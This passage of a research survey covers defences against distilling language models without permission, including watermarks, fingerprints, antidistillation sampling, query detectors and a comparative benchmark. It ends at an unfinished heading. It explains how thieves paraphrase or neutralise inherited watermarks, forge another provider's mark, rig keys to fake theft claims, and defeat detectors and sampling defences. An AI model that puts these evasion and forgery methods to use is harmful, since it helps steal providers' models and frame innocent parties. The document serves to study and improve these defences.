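A provider might change its watermark key in case somebody has learned it or worked out some of its green lists. The new key gives every window a new green list, unrelated to the old one. A student trained on answers watermarked with the old key keeps the preferences that key produced, and a test with the new key won't detect them. The provider therefore has to store its retired keys for as long as it might want to accuse anyone of copying its model.

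Changing keys often also weakens the mark each key leaves. Suppose a thief collects the same number of answers every month for ten months. With one key throughout, 27% of his student's tokens are green instead of 25%. If the provider changes the key every month, only a tenth of the training text carries any one mark, and the excess for each key might shrink from two percentage points to 0.2. With 10,000 tokens, z then falls from 4.6 to about 0.5, and testing a single key as reliably as before would take a million tokens. Combining the results for all ten keys raises z only to about 1.5.

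Chang and colleagues' finding about mixed data raises the same concern, because their new test did no better than chance when 10% of the text carried the mark. A provider that cares about distillation should therefore change its key rarely. However, a key used only briefly can help date the copying. If a student has the mark of a key used only in April, at least some of its training text was written in April.

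Desyatirikov's audit hints at how often Anthropic changes its watermark keys. He asked Claude models to choose one of four fruits after a long number, and changed only the number's last digit. In September, the last digit strongly affected the choices of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked, but had much less effect on those of Claude Sonnet 5, which was not listed. By November, Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked too, and its choices followed nearly the same pattern as Fable's in September. If the watermark caused both patterns, the two models share keys that did not change between September and November.

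The evidence is inconclusive. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also listed as marked by November, showed no such pattern, and an unmarked open model's choices varied with the last digit about as much as Fable's. Desyatirikov's main test on Fable also failed to settle the question under the rules he had set in advance, because Fable refused some numbers more often than others.

A provider could also give every account its own key, so that a watermark found in a student would identify the account that collected the text. This would conflict with Anthropic's assurance that its watermark contains no information about users. It would also fail against the large account networks, because each key would mark too little of the text. With one key for each of the 24,000 accounts reported in February, the average key would have marked only about 0.004% of the exchanges.

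## How an inherited watermark is removed or forged

Tests for an inherited watermark rely on the thief training his student model on the teacher model's unaltered answers and leaving the student's output unedited. A thief who expects such a test can reword the answers before training or correct the student's output afterwards. A watermark can also incriminate the wrong party, because someone can forge it or a student can inherit it from text its maker found on the web.

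### Rewording the answers or correcting the student

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to remove an inherited watermark. General paraphrasing uses another model to reword the teacher's answers before training, without any information about the watermark. Targeted paraphrasing also steers the rewording away from words the watermark appears to favour. Neutralisation leaves the training text unchanged, so the student inherits the watermark, but software cancels the inherited word preferences whenever the student generates text. The last two methods need an estimate of those preferences, which the thief can make without the secret key, the provider's detector or the teacher's token probabilities.

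The teacher was GLM-4-9b-chat, with 9 billion parameters, and each student was trained on 200,000 of its question-and-answer pairs. The students were Llama models with 7 billion and about 1 billion parameters. The table shows typical p-values for the larger student, calculated only from its answers. Lower values are stronger evidence of the watermark.

| Teacher's watermark | Tokens tested | Student of an unmarked teacher | No removal | General paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralisation |
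|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token window | 30,000 | 0.36 | 10^−78 | 10^−7 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Green list, two-token window | 1 million | 0.48 | 10^−23 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, one-token window | 30,000 | 0.31 | 10^−28 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

General paraphrasing left strong evidence of the green-list watermark with a one-token window. None of the other removal tests left enough evidence to support an accusation of model theft. With SynthID-Text and a two-token window, the larger student model showed no watermark even before removal. The smaller student's watermark was detectable before removal, with a p-value of about 10^−32, but all three methods removed it.

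With a three-token window, neither watermark was detectable in a million tokens from the larger student, even though nobody had tried to remove them. In the TextSeal experiment, Sander and colleagues did detect watermarks with three-token windows, but they had the student's weights and the exact traces it was trained on.

Some of the watermark seems to survive neutralisation in the larger student, although Pan and colleagues conclude that targeted paraphrasing and neutralisation eliminate it. For the green list with a one-token window, the p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, which is consistent with a faint but constant excess of green tokens. If the trend continued, the p-value would be about 0.00002 with 100,000 tokens. The smaller student showed no such trend. The p-values are rough, because some students of unmarked teachers scored 0.99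 or more, where an accurate test would give about 0.5 on average.

### What removal costs the thief

Paraphrasing removed the watermark, along with much of what the student had learned from the teacher. The next table shows the larger student's results, averaged over the six watermark settings in the main experiment. The first test has multiple-choice science questions. The second has open-ended tasks in writing, reasoning, mathematics and programming, marked out of 10.

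| Larger student | Science questions | Open-ended tasks | Preparation on eight GPUs | Added delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 41.8% | 2.6 | – | – |
| Distilled, mark left in | 45.1% | 4.1 | – | – |
| General paraphrasing | 42.6% | 3.2 | 31.8 hours | None |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 41.0% | 2.7 | 37.1 hours | None |
| Neutralisation | 45.2% | 4.0 | 3.6 hours | 0.0068 seconds |

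On the open-ended tasks, the student kept about a third of its gain after general paraphrasing and almost none after targeted paraphrasing. With either kind of paraphrasing, the smaller student scored lower on these tasks than it had before distillation. A thief who has to paraphrase the stolen answers may therefore gain little from training on them.

Neutralisation preserved almost all of the gain. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how much each kind of learning depends on context. They took 1,000 passages that all ended in "the" and compared how training changed the student's predictions for the next word. Subject knowledge changed the predictions differently in each passage, while the watermark changed them almost identically. Software can therefore cancel the repeated change without disturbing much else.

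Neutralisation adds about 3.4 seconds to a 500-token answer, which is a real drawback for a commercial service. It also works only while the thief controls the software that runs the student. If he publishes the student's weights, they do not include the correction, so the provider can test the uncorrected model.

The experiments covered one teacher, two small students and mainly English text. Pan did the work during an internship at Zhipu AI. The US agencies later listed the company, under the name Z.AI, among those distilling American models. The research was public, so the connection is not evidence that Zhipu used these methods.

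### Several teachers in one training set

A student can also lose most of a mark without deliberate removal if its maker combines answers from several providers. Pan and colleagues first tried an extreme case, in which two teachers used opposite green lists and each wrote half of the training data. The p-value was about 10^−28 with one teacher, but with both it was 0.28 for one key and 0.72 for the other, because the preferences cancelled out.

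Two real providers are unlikely to have opposite lists. In a more realistic test, one teacher used a green list and the other used SynthID-Text. The green-list p-value rose from about 10^−28 to 10^−8, and the SynthID-Text p-value rose from 10^−10 to 0.003. The test used about 10,000 tokens of the student's output, so a provider could still have detected both marks by collecting more. But when Pan and colleagues added more teachers with random keys and kept the total training data constant, detection became steadily harder and the student's performance stayed stable.

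### Forging another provider's mark

Watermark inheritance also makes forgery possible. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained a student model on a teacher's watermarked text, estimated how the watermark influenced the student's word choices, and added that influence to an unmarked model. The watermark detector then often attributed that model's text to the teacher. A propagandist could use this method to make a false news story appear to come from a well-known company's model.

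In tests on book reports with the green-list watermark, the detector accepted 70% of forgeries of an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 75% of the teacher's own texts. For a 3-billion-parameter teacher, it accepted 99% of forgeries and 79% of genuine texts. A forger can make the mark stronger than the original, so a very strong mark does not show that a text is genuine.

The attack was less consistent against SynthID-Text. In creative writing, the detector accepted 84% and 89% of forgeries of the two teachers. In book reports it accepted 13% and 6%, about the same as for models that carried no mark (9% and 7%). The book report results don't support An and colleagues' claim that their method has a "universal ability" to imitate watermarks. They had also set the detector to accept 1% of unmarked texts, so its rate of false matches in book reports was several times higher than intended.

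A provider that stores its answers can check a suspicious text against its access log. If the log contains nothing similar, the text is probably a forgery. A provider whose contracts forbid storage can't do this, and a forger could choose that provider for this reason. An and colleagues do not propose a defence.

Forgery also weakens watermark evidence of model theft, though less directly. An and colleagues collected 10,000 marked texts to imitate the mark, and the detector accepted 70% of the forgeries. With 4,000 texts, it accepted 49%. A forger therefore has to gather thousands of the provider's answers first, but can then publish any amount of marked text. Another lab may train on that text without knowing where the mark came from.

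### Accusing a model that nobody copied

An accuser may also fabricate the evidence. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for image classifiers. In the schemes it examines, the owner keeps a secret set of pictures that the owner's model mislabels in unusual ways. A judge shows the pictures to a suspect model and, if it gives the same wrong labels often enough, concludes that it was copied from the owner's model.

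A dishonest accuser can choose pictures that mislead almost every model trained for the task. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, and the same changes often fool other classifiers. An independent model then gives the accuser's wrong labels, although it isn't a copy. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested false claims against several well-known ones. They report that the claims succeeded in realistic conditions against every scheme tested, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. *FIT-Print (2025)* found the same weakness in three methods that compare models' answers. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

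Registering the evidence in advance doesn't prevent false accusations. In Liu and colleagues' study, the accuser had to deposit a timestamped code that fixed the pictures and labels before the suspect model existed. The attack still worked, because pictures that mislead most current models will probably mislead future ones too.

The judge's threshold also matters. Suppose three independent models give the accuser's labels on 3, 5 and 8 of 100 pictures, and three real copies do so on 70, 80 and 90. A threshold just above 8 catches every copy but makes a false claim easy. A threshold of 70 makes false claims much harder but lets a thief escape by altering his copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average of all six counts, about 43 here, the most sensible choice in practice. The judge should set the threshold before any claim arrives and apply it to everyone.

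These experiments did not involve text watermarks, but an accuser could manipulate a watermark test in a similar way by choosing the key. If he tries a million keys on an innocent model, the best one will typically give a p-value of about one in a million. Registering one key before the suspect model appears prevents this search. But before registering, he could still search for a key whose green lists contain the most common continuations in ordinary English. For example, nearly every model writes "much" after "thank you very", so a key that makes "much" green there would count as evidence against all of them.

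To prevent this, a neutral party could help draw the key at random when the provider registers it. A neutral expert should also run the test. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, the judge needs only API access to the suspect model and can test it without the model's owner knowing.

The expert should run the same test on control models that cannot have learned the mark, such as those released before the provider first used the key. If the controls also score high, the test is faulty or the accuser has rigged it. The controls should resemble the suspect model in size, language and subject, because a model that writes differently may not repeat the phrases that cause a false result.

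### Marked text on the public web

None of these checks helps when the mark is real but the suspect model's maker never queried the API. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) note in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that their test shows only whether a student model trained on any fingerprinted data.

Stray marked text on the web, such as the press releases mentioned earlier, would probably leave only a weak mark, but a public dataset could leave a much stronger one. Suppose a university researcher collects 50,000 marked answers from Claude and publishes them, and a start-up trains a small model only on those answers. Its model would carry as strong a mark as a thief's, although the start-up never had an account with Anthropic. Whether the start-up did anything wrong would depend on the dataset's licence and on what it knew about the source.

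A control model trained on ordinary web text from the same period can show how much of the mark comes from general exposure, but it can't rule out a particular dataset as the source. To do that, an investigator would need the suspect's training records or would have to search public datasets for the provider's answers.

The investigator can also use the provider's access log, because the watermark test is stronger on text that a student model learned from. The investigator could test the suspect model on answers sent to a suspicious group of accounts, then on an equal number of answers about the same subjects sent to other customers. If only the first set gives a very low p-value, the suspect model probably learned from those accounts' answers. That result would not show who passed the answers on, because an account holder may have sold or published them.

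### Marks designed for a student to learn

Pan and colleagues recommend that providers use a greater variety of watermarks, so that a thief can't rely on one method of removal. Some existing schemes mark whole sentences instead of single tokens, but they are hard to use in a live service because the provider can't send each word as soon as the model writes it.

Xu and colleagues instead try to make the mark easier for a student to learn. An ordinary green-list watermark gives every green token the same bonus, including tokens that hardly any model would choose. Antidistillation fingerprinting concentrates on plausible tokens. The provider doesn't know what the thief's student looks like, so a small substitute model, called the proxy, estimates how likely a student would be to choose each token. The adjustment to token *t* is

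Δ_t = q_t × (G_t − L),

where *q_t* is the proxy's probability for the token, *G_t* is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens.

Suppose after "the damage was" the proxy gives "severe" a probability of 0.50, "serious" 0.40, "extensive" 0.09 and "purple" 0.01. Only "serious" and "purple" are green, so *L* is 0.41. The adjustment is 0.40 × 0.59 = 0.236 for "serious", 0.50 × (−0.41) = −0.205 for "severe", and 0.006 for "purple". The provider multiplies these adjustments by a chosen strength and adds them to the teacher's scores. At a strength of 10, "serious" gains about 2.4, "severe" loses about 2.1, and "purple" barely changes. A normal green-list watermark would raise "purple" as much as "serious".

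The formula estimates how much training on each token would increase the proxy's preference for green tokens. Calculating this exactly for every possible token would be too slow, so Xu and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that training can change all the token scores about equally easily.

The method was tested on school mathematics, conversation and programming, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. The mathematics experiment used 100 students trained on fingerprinted answers and 100 trained on normal ones. In the hardest and most realistic set-up, the provider saw only the student's answers, did not have its training text, and had used a proxy from a different model family. The new method detected 55% of the fingerprinted students without a false alarm, compared with 24% for the green-list watermark. However, the actual false positive rate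 could be as high as about 3%, because only 100 unmarked students were tested.

The fingerprint also made the teacher's answers worse. At the strength used in that comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the mathematical problems, compared with about 80% under a milder fingerprint. Few paying customers would accept such a loss, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only traffic they suspect of extraction. Honest customers whom the query detector flags by mistake would then get more wrong answers. A thief with only some accounts under suspicion would also get a mixture of fingerprinted and normal answers. The fingerprint weakened as the share of fingerprinted answers fell, and at very low shares neither method worked well.

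Xu and colleagues also varied the student's training, for example by adjusting all its weights instead of a small added set, and their method still gave stronger evidence than the green list. They did not test paraphrasing, neutralisation or forgery. Neutralisation could be a serious threat because the fingerprint still depends on the last two tokens, and Pan and colleagues' method cancels that kind of pattern. A mark that students learn more easily may also be easier to forge.

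*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* marks reasoning traces by rewriting them, and it tests two ways to remove the mark. One deletes the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and the other paraphrases the traces with a model. The paper concludes that any change strong enough to hide the mark also ruins the reasoning that the thief wanted, which fits Pan and colleagues' results for paraphrasing. But both tests altered the training text, so the conclusion does not extend to neutralisation, which leaves the text intact and acts on the finished student. Neutralisation might still fail here, because it relies on the mark depending on the last few tokens, and a rewritten trace could carry its mark in some other way.

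## Sampling that makes outputs worse training data

A watermark or fingerprint can help prove copying after a thief has trained a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes making that training less successful by changing how the teacher model picks each token. The aim is to make the teacher's reasoning traces as unhelpful as possible for training a student while keeping the teacher's answers useful.

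### Tilting the choice of tokens

As with antidistillation fingerprinting, the provider uses a small proxy student in place of the thief's unknown model. It also needs a set of problems in the subject it wants to protect, such as school mathematics, and a loss that measures how badly the proxy does on them. Before serving any customers, the provider computes *g*, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would raise this loss fastest. It then saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction, which makes the copy a little worse at mathematics.

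Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the provider runs both copies on the text so far and compares their probabilities for every candidate. Training on a token makes a student more likely to write it. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to push a student's weights in the same harmful direction. The harm score of token *x* is

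Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ_P + εg) − log p(x; θ_P)] / ε,

where p(x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to *x* after the text so far, θ_P stands for the proxy's weights, and ε is a very small number (0.0001 in the experiments). The provider then draws the next token with probability

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp[log p(x; θ_T) / τ + λΔ(x)].

Here θ_T is the teacher's weights, τ is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is zero, the teacher's sampling is unchanged. The table gives an invented example with three possible tokens, τ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

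| Token | Normal probability | Harm score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | −1 | 0.31 |
| then | 0.35 | 1 | 0.50 |
| fiber | 0.05 | 3 | 0.19 |

Swapping "so" for "then" does a customer no harm. But the absurd "fiber" is now almost four times as likely, and once it appears, the model has to continue from it.

### What the teacher loses

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter proxy from the Qwen family and a 3-billion-parameter student from the Llama family. They chose the proxy and student from different families because a real provider would have to guess which model the student was. They tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, which is harder.

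Raising the teacher's temperature, which was tested for comparison, also spoils the traces by making the teacher's choices more random. But the student fell below its accuracy before distillation only when the temperature was so high that the teacher solved just 20% of the problems. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still solved 70%.

That is a much better trade, but few customers would accept it. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) later measured 87% accuracy for the same teacher on GSM8K without a defence, so at 70% a customer loses about one correct answer in five.

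Accuracy also understates the damage to the outputs. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a trace about a painter's sales repeats "fiber" several times and includes a refusal to do the calculation, but the model then gives the correct answer, $1,200. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language halfway through an English problem. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, software prompted the teacher for a final answer after it had finished writing, so the teacher could be marked correct on a problem where a customer would have received only muddled text.

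The right strength setting, λ, also depends on the proxy model. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and left λ unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. A provider that updates its proxy has to retune the defence before serving customers.

### A retrained final layer

*DOGe* (2025) builds the defence into the teacher's weights, so the provider doesn't need to run a proxy for every token. The provider retrains only the final layer, which computes the token scores. The training aims to keep the teacher predicting correct text while moving its probabilities away from those of several proxy students. A setting controls the balance between these two goals.

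This keeps the compute needed to serve answers low, but the provider can't adjust the defence's strength without retraining, or easily turn it off for trusted customers unless it keeps two final layers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* considers DOGe effective but says that its text, like that of antidistillation sampling, is sometimes unnatural.

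### Traces rewritten down to two words

In trace rewriting, the provider leaves the teacher unchanged and uses a second model to rewrite each finished trace before the customer receives it. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, the provider has another model propose several, trains proxy students on the traces each one produces, and scores each instruction by how much accuracy the students lose. The proposing model then uses the scores to generate better instructions in the next round.

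The reported results are the strongest of any method here. Rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. On GSM8K, a Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. The method is supposed to preserve the meaning of the whole trace as well as the answer.

Allouah and colleagues found that the rewritten GSM8K traces the researchers had released for training student models had a median length of two words, down from 240. 72% had five words or fewer, so most can contain little more than the answer. In this dataset at least, the method did roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic do when they hide their models' reasoning. Customers still get the answer, but they can't check the working.

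### "Lossless" sampling and its assumption about accounts

In what Diao and colleagues call lossless anti-distillation sampling, the provider controls only the random numbers used to pick tokens. It sorts questions into groups by meaning, counts each account's questions in each group, and uses the group and the count to determine the random numbers. If two accounts each ask their first question about broken windscreens, the teacher uses the same random numbers for both, and the answers will probably be similar. An account's second windscreen question gets new random numbers.

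Here, a defence is "lossless" if each answer that an account receives has the same probability as it would without the defence, and the answers within one account are independent of each other. Both conditions hold for every account, including a thief's. The defence harms a thief only when he combines answers from many accounts, because those answers repeat each other.

In the simplest case, with no questions, a thief who collects 20,000 outputs through each of 50 accounts would have a million outputs but only 20,000 different ones. A standard bound on the gap between a student model's training error and its error on new examples shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so it would be about seven times (√50) as large as with a million independent outputs. With questions, the effect depends on how many groups the thief's questions fall into, and the proof requires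 far fewer groups than accounts.

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of their normal gain across five combinations of student and test. On GSM8K, for example, normal distillation raised a Llama student's score from 43.6% to 73.4%, and distillation under the defence raised it to 62.7%. The experiment also favoured the defence, because the simulated thief sent ten versions of every question. A thief who didn't repeat questions in this way would lose less. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the protection weakens as the questions spread over more groups, and that a thief who worked out the grouping could send similar questions through the same account.

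Imperfect matching can also remove most of the effect. In an experiment with image generators, fully coupling the random numbers raised the student's FID, an error measure for generated images, from 8.5 to 29.8. The FID rose only to 9.2 when the random numbers were 70% shared and the provider put 70% of requests in the right group.

The guarantee to honest customers assumes that each has one account. Diao and colleagues point out that academic evaluators who query a model from many accounts would get less varied answers, and recommend offering them a separate route without the coupling. If two start-ups each ask for a company name in exactly the same words, as their first question in that group, they will also get the same suggestion, and neither could tell this from its own account.

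### Students that choose what to learn from

Most of these results assume a passive thief, who asks each question once and trains equally on every answer. Allouah and colleagues instead describe distillation as a game. The provider alters the teacher's outputs but has to keep them close to the originals, and the thief then decides how much weight to give each output in training.

Their adaptive student estimates how much each example would improve its performance on a separate set of problems. An example with estimated value *v* gets a weight proportional to e^(ηv), where η controls how selective the student is. With η = 1, two examples with values of 1 and −1 would split their combined weight 88% to 12%. A page of "fiber" then has little influence on the student. The thief needs some problems with known solutions for this, but no extra queries.

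Allouah and colleagues also derived Product-of-Experts from the game, a defence that needs less compute. It averages the log-probabilities of the teacher and a proxy student, which makes a token rarer in the output if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the proxy does. The table shows their results on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate an answer |
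|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling appears to give the provider 23 points of protection against the passive student while lowering the teacher's accuracy by five points. Against the adaptive student, the protection drops to about five points for the same loss of accuracy, and answers take nearly three times as long. Product-of-Experts does slightly better with smaller drawbacks. A language model also rated its traces as easier to check, and the model's grades agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 30. Allouah and colleagues regard the adaptive results as a minimum for what a thief could recover, since the thief in their tests neither chose the questions nor asked for new answers.

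Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, gave the thief some of these options. Deleting repeated passages from the traces restored much of the student's accuracy. Simple filtering had helped only a little in Allouah and colleagues' work, but they threw away whole traces, while Libon and colleagues kept the useful remainder. Asking again when an answer was wrong recovered most of the rest, as did using an API feature that lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic removed that feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6.

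A thief can also continue training the student after distillation, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this against three strengths of antidistillation sampling, with a student of only 500 million parameters, and concluded that the defence breaks easily.

Some attempts to clean the traces fail. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a defence that changes the style and structure of the traces. Student models trained on the changed traces still did worse after a paraphrasing program had reworded whole paragraphs.

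### Whether anything useful to a customer also helps a student

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) states the main objection to all these methods, which is that any output useful to a legitimate customer is also useful for distillation. Jiang tested nine ways of altering finished answers, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 10,000 questions. The table shows the strongest version of each type. The teacher's scores show the quality of the answers a customer would get.

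| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.2 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.4 | about 72% |
| 30% replaced with wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.6 | about 60% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.1 | about 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.7 | 12.6% |

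Paraphrasing, wrong answers and shorter answers all harmed the mathematical answers customers received more than they harmed the student model's mathematics. Removing the worked steps was the only change that seriously damaged the student, but it appears to have ruined the teacher model's performance too.

The result in the last row is doubtful, because deleting the working from a finished solution should leave the final answer in place and hardly change the teacher's score. The fall to 12.6% suggests that the software often lost the correct answer along with the working. The student would then have trained on many wrong or missing answers, and the experiment may exaggerate both the protection and the drop in the teacher's score. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, from the same family, and left out methods like Savani and colleagues' that act while the teacher is generating text.

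Other results support the objection more firmly. Libon and colleagues point out that if a defence makes the teacher give more wrong answers, honest customers will ask again, and a thief can do the same without standing out. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, both need about 1.4 attempts on average per correct answer. When the researchers limited the thief to the number of queries an honest customer would need, the thief's student model recovered nearly all of its normal accuracy at the stronger settings of antidistillation sampling.

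But customers and student models don't need exactly the same things. A customer with a word problem may need only the number. Allouah and colleagues trained a small Llama model on GSM8K questions and bare answers, and it scored 3.4%. When they trained it on solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models, it scored between 52% and 55%. On MATH the difference was smaller, with 11% for bare answers and 12% to 16% for solutions. A provider can therefore make its outputs less useful for training by giving customers the answer without the full reasoning.

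Sampling can't make a good answer worse training data when the answer itself is what the student model needs. A program contains its own solution, and in Jiang's tests no defence lowered the student's programming score by more than three points. The same probably applies to explanations and legal drafts. For these outputs, the provider has to either let the student learn or give its customers something worse.

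### Telling customers about altered outputs

The US agencies recommend secretly altering the answers they give suspected distillers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats antidistillation as a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting somebody's training data, and designs it to be hard to detect. If distillers can't recognise the altered answers, paying customers who receive them probably can't either.

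Some providers may already try to make their outputs worse training data. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to that analysis, the API silently added invented tool descriptions to the model's instructions in sessions with Anthropic's command-line program. Libon and colleagues count this as a defence against distillation.

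The provider has the strongest reason to keep secret which individual answers it has altered. If they were labelled, a thief could discard them and train on the rest. A general statement that the provider may alter reasoning traces reveals much less. A competent thief will inspect the data anyway, and the adaptive student doesn't need to know which defence the provider uses.

Customers need that general statement because they may rely on the part that has changed. Without it, a researcher who measures a model's accuracy through the API would publish a figure that is too low and not know why.

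A provider should not secretly give customers deliberately wrong answers. The mildest version Jiang tested replaced 5% of answers. At that rate, about 100 policyholders a day would get false information about their cover from the insurance firm's help page, and the firm might be liable.

A provider could state in its contract which parts of the output it may alter, promise never to falsify the final answer, and offer unaltered outputs to customers it has checked. Companies with permission to distil the model need unaltered outputs anyway, because an effective defence would spoil their training data too.

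## Ten defences tested against six extraction attacks

Most of the experiments described so far tested one defence against one or two attacks, with different models and amounts of data, so their results are hard to compare. The benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 tests ten defences under common conditions, with the text-only thief and the 1,000-query budget described earlier. In these tests, the teacher is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student starts as a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

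The benchmark does not rank the defences overall, because they have different purposes. Liu and colleagues count the batches of attack queries and honest queries flagged by each of three query detectors (MMD, PRADA and SEAT). They measure how much worse the student becomes under each of three methods that alter answers (antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting). They also test whether the student inherits each of three marks (antidistillation fingerprinting, GINSEW and the green-list watermark from the radioactivity experiments). The tenth defence, DuFFin, compares finished models and does not alter the answers.

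They measure a student's capability by its average accuracy on six public tests. They measure its fidelity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate the similarity between the student's and the teacher's answers to the same 3,000 prompts. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated sentences score about 0 or slightly less.

### The six attacks

The table describes the attacks and shows how well they worked without any defence. These results come from a different pair of models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student.

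| Attack | How it gets its queries | How it trains the student | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Takes them from a fixed pool | On the teacher's answers, unchanged | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Same pool | Starts with SeqKD's student and trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| LoRD | Same pool | Repeatedly compares the student's attempts with the teacher's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 |
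| GAD | Same pool | Trains the student to fool a second model that tries to tell its answers from the teacher's | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | Puts questions from the pool into templates | On the answer text extracted from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Expands three starting questions with templates and follow-up questions | On the teacher's answers, unchanged | 59.10% | 0.349 |

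Model Leeching's student solved about as many tasks as SeqKD's but wrote very differently from the teacher, because it learned only from the extracted answers. The two most elaborate training methods, LoRD and GAD, did worse than simple imitation. GAD's student was the best of the six at school mathematics, but more than half of the four-word sequences in its answers were repetitions.

These attacks may not have extracted much. SeqKD's student scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many queries made almost no difference, the student probably had most of this ability before training. Its accuracy before training would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

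They also tested only 27 of the 60 possible combinations of defence and attack. They tested the altered answers, the marks and DuFFin against SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, and the query detectors against SeqKD and QEDKS.

### Natural questions escaped the query detectors

Each detector classified batches of 50 queries, with 20 batches from each attack. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 QEDKS batches. MMD flagged none of the 20 SeqKD batches, and SEAT flagged one. PRADA flagged one SeqKD batch, no QEDKS batches and one of the four honest batches.

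In its original tests, MMD caught every window made up entirely of extraction queries, but those windows contained material such as medical questions or Wikipedia text, which differed from the provider's usual traffic. In the benchmark's fixed pool, 80% of the queries are prompts that real people sent to chatbots, so they look like ordinary use. QEDKS turned its three starting questions into 498 queries built from templates and 499 follow-ups, which are much easier to recognise. LoRD, SODA and GAD use the same pool as SeqKD, so they would presumably escape detection too.

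MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but four honest batches are weak evidence. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still raise no false alarms on four batches about once in 16 tries. The paper also doesn't report where the honest queries came from. If they were chatbot prompts from the same collection as the pool, no detector could have separated them from SeqKD's queries.

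Dong, one of the benchmark's researchers, helped develop both MMD and QEDKS. The benchmark still reports an unfavourable result for MMD, as the detector missed every SeqKD batch.

### Altered answers hurt one student clearly

The next table shows how each method of altering answers changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
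| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a clear effect. It also lowered the QEDKS student's fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. The other changes are about one point or less, and Liu and colleagues report one value per condition, with no margin of error, so some or all of these small changes may be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the attacks use the teacher's answers differently. SODA, for instance, turns them into pairs of better and worse answers, which might weaken the effect of a spoiled answer.

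A simpler explanation is the amount of training. With the published settings and a single processor, SeqKD adjusts the student's weights about 31 times. QEDKS adjusts them 125 times, because it goes through its answers twice in smaller batches, and its learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is ten times as high. Even without any defence, the SeqKD student's fidelity was −0.019, meaning its answers were no closer to the teacher's than unrelated text would be, so a defence had little learning to disrupt.

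The choice of queries also put these defences at a disadvantage. Their developers had tested them mainly on mathematical reasoning, but only about 6% of the queries in the pool come from mathematical problem sets. A thief who wanted a model that is good at mathematics would send far more mathematical queries, and the defences might then have a larger effect.

### Marks that did not reach the student

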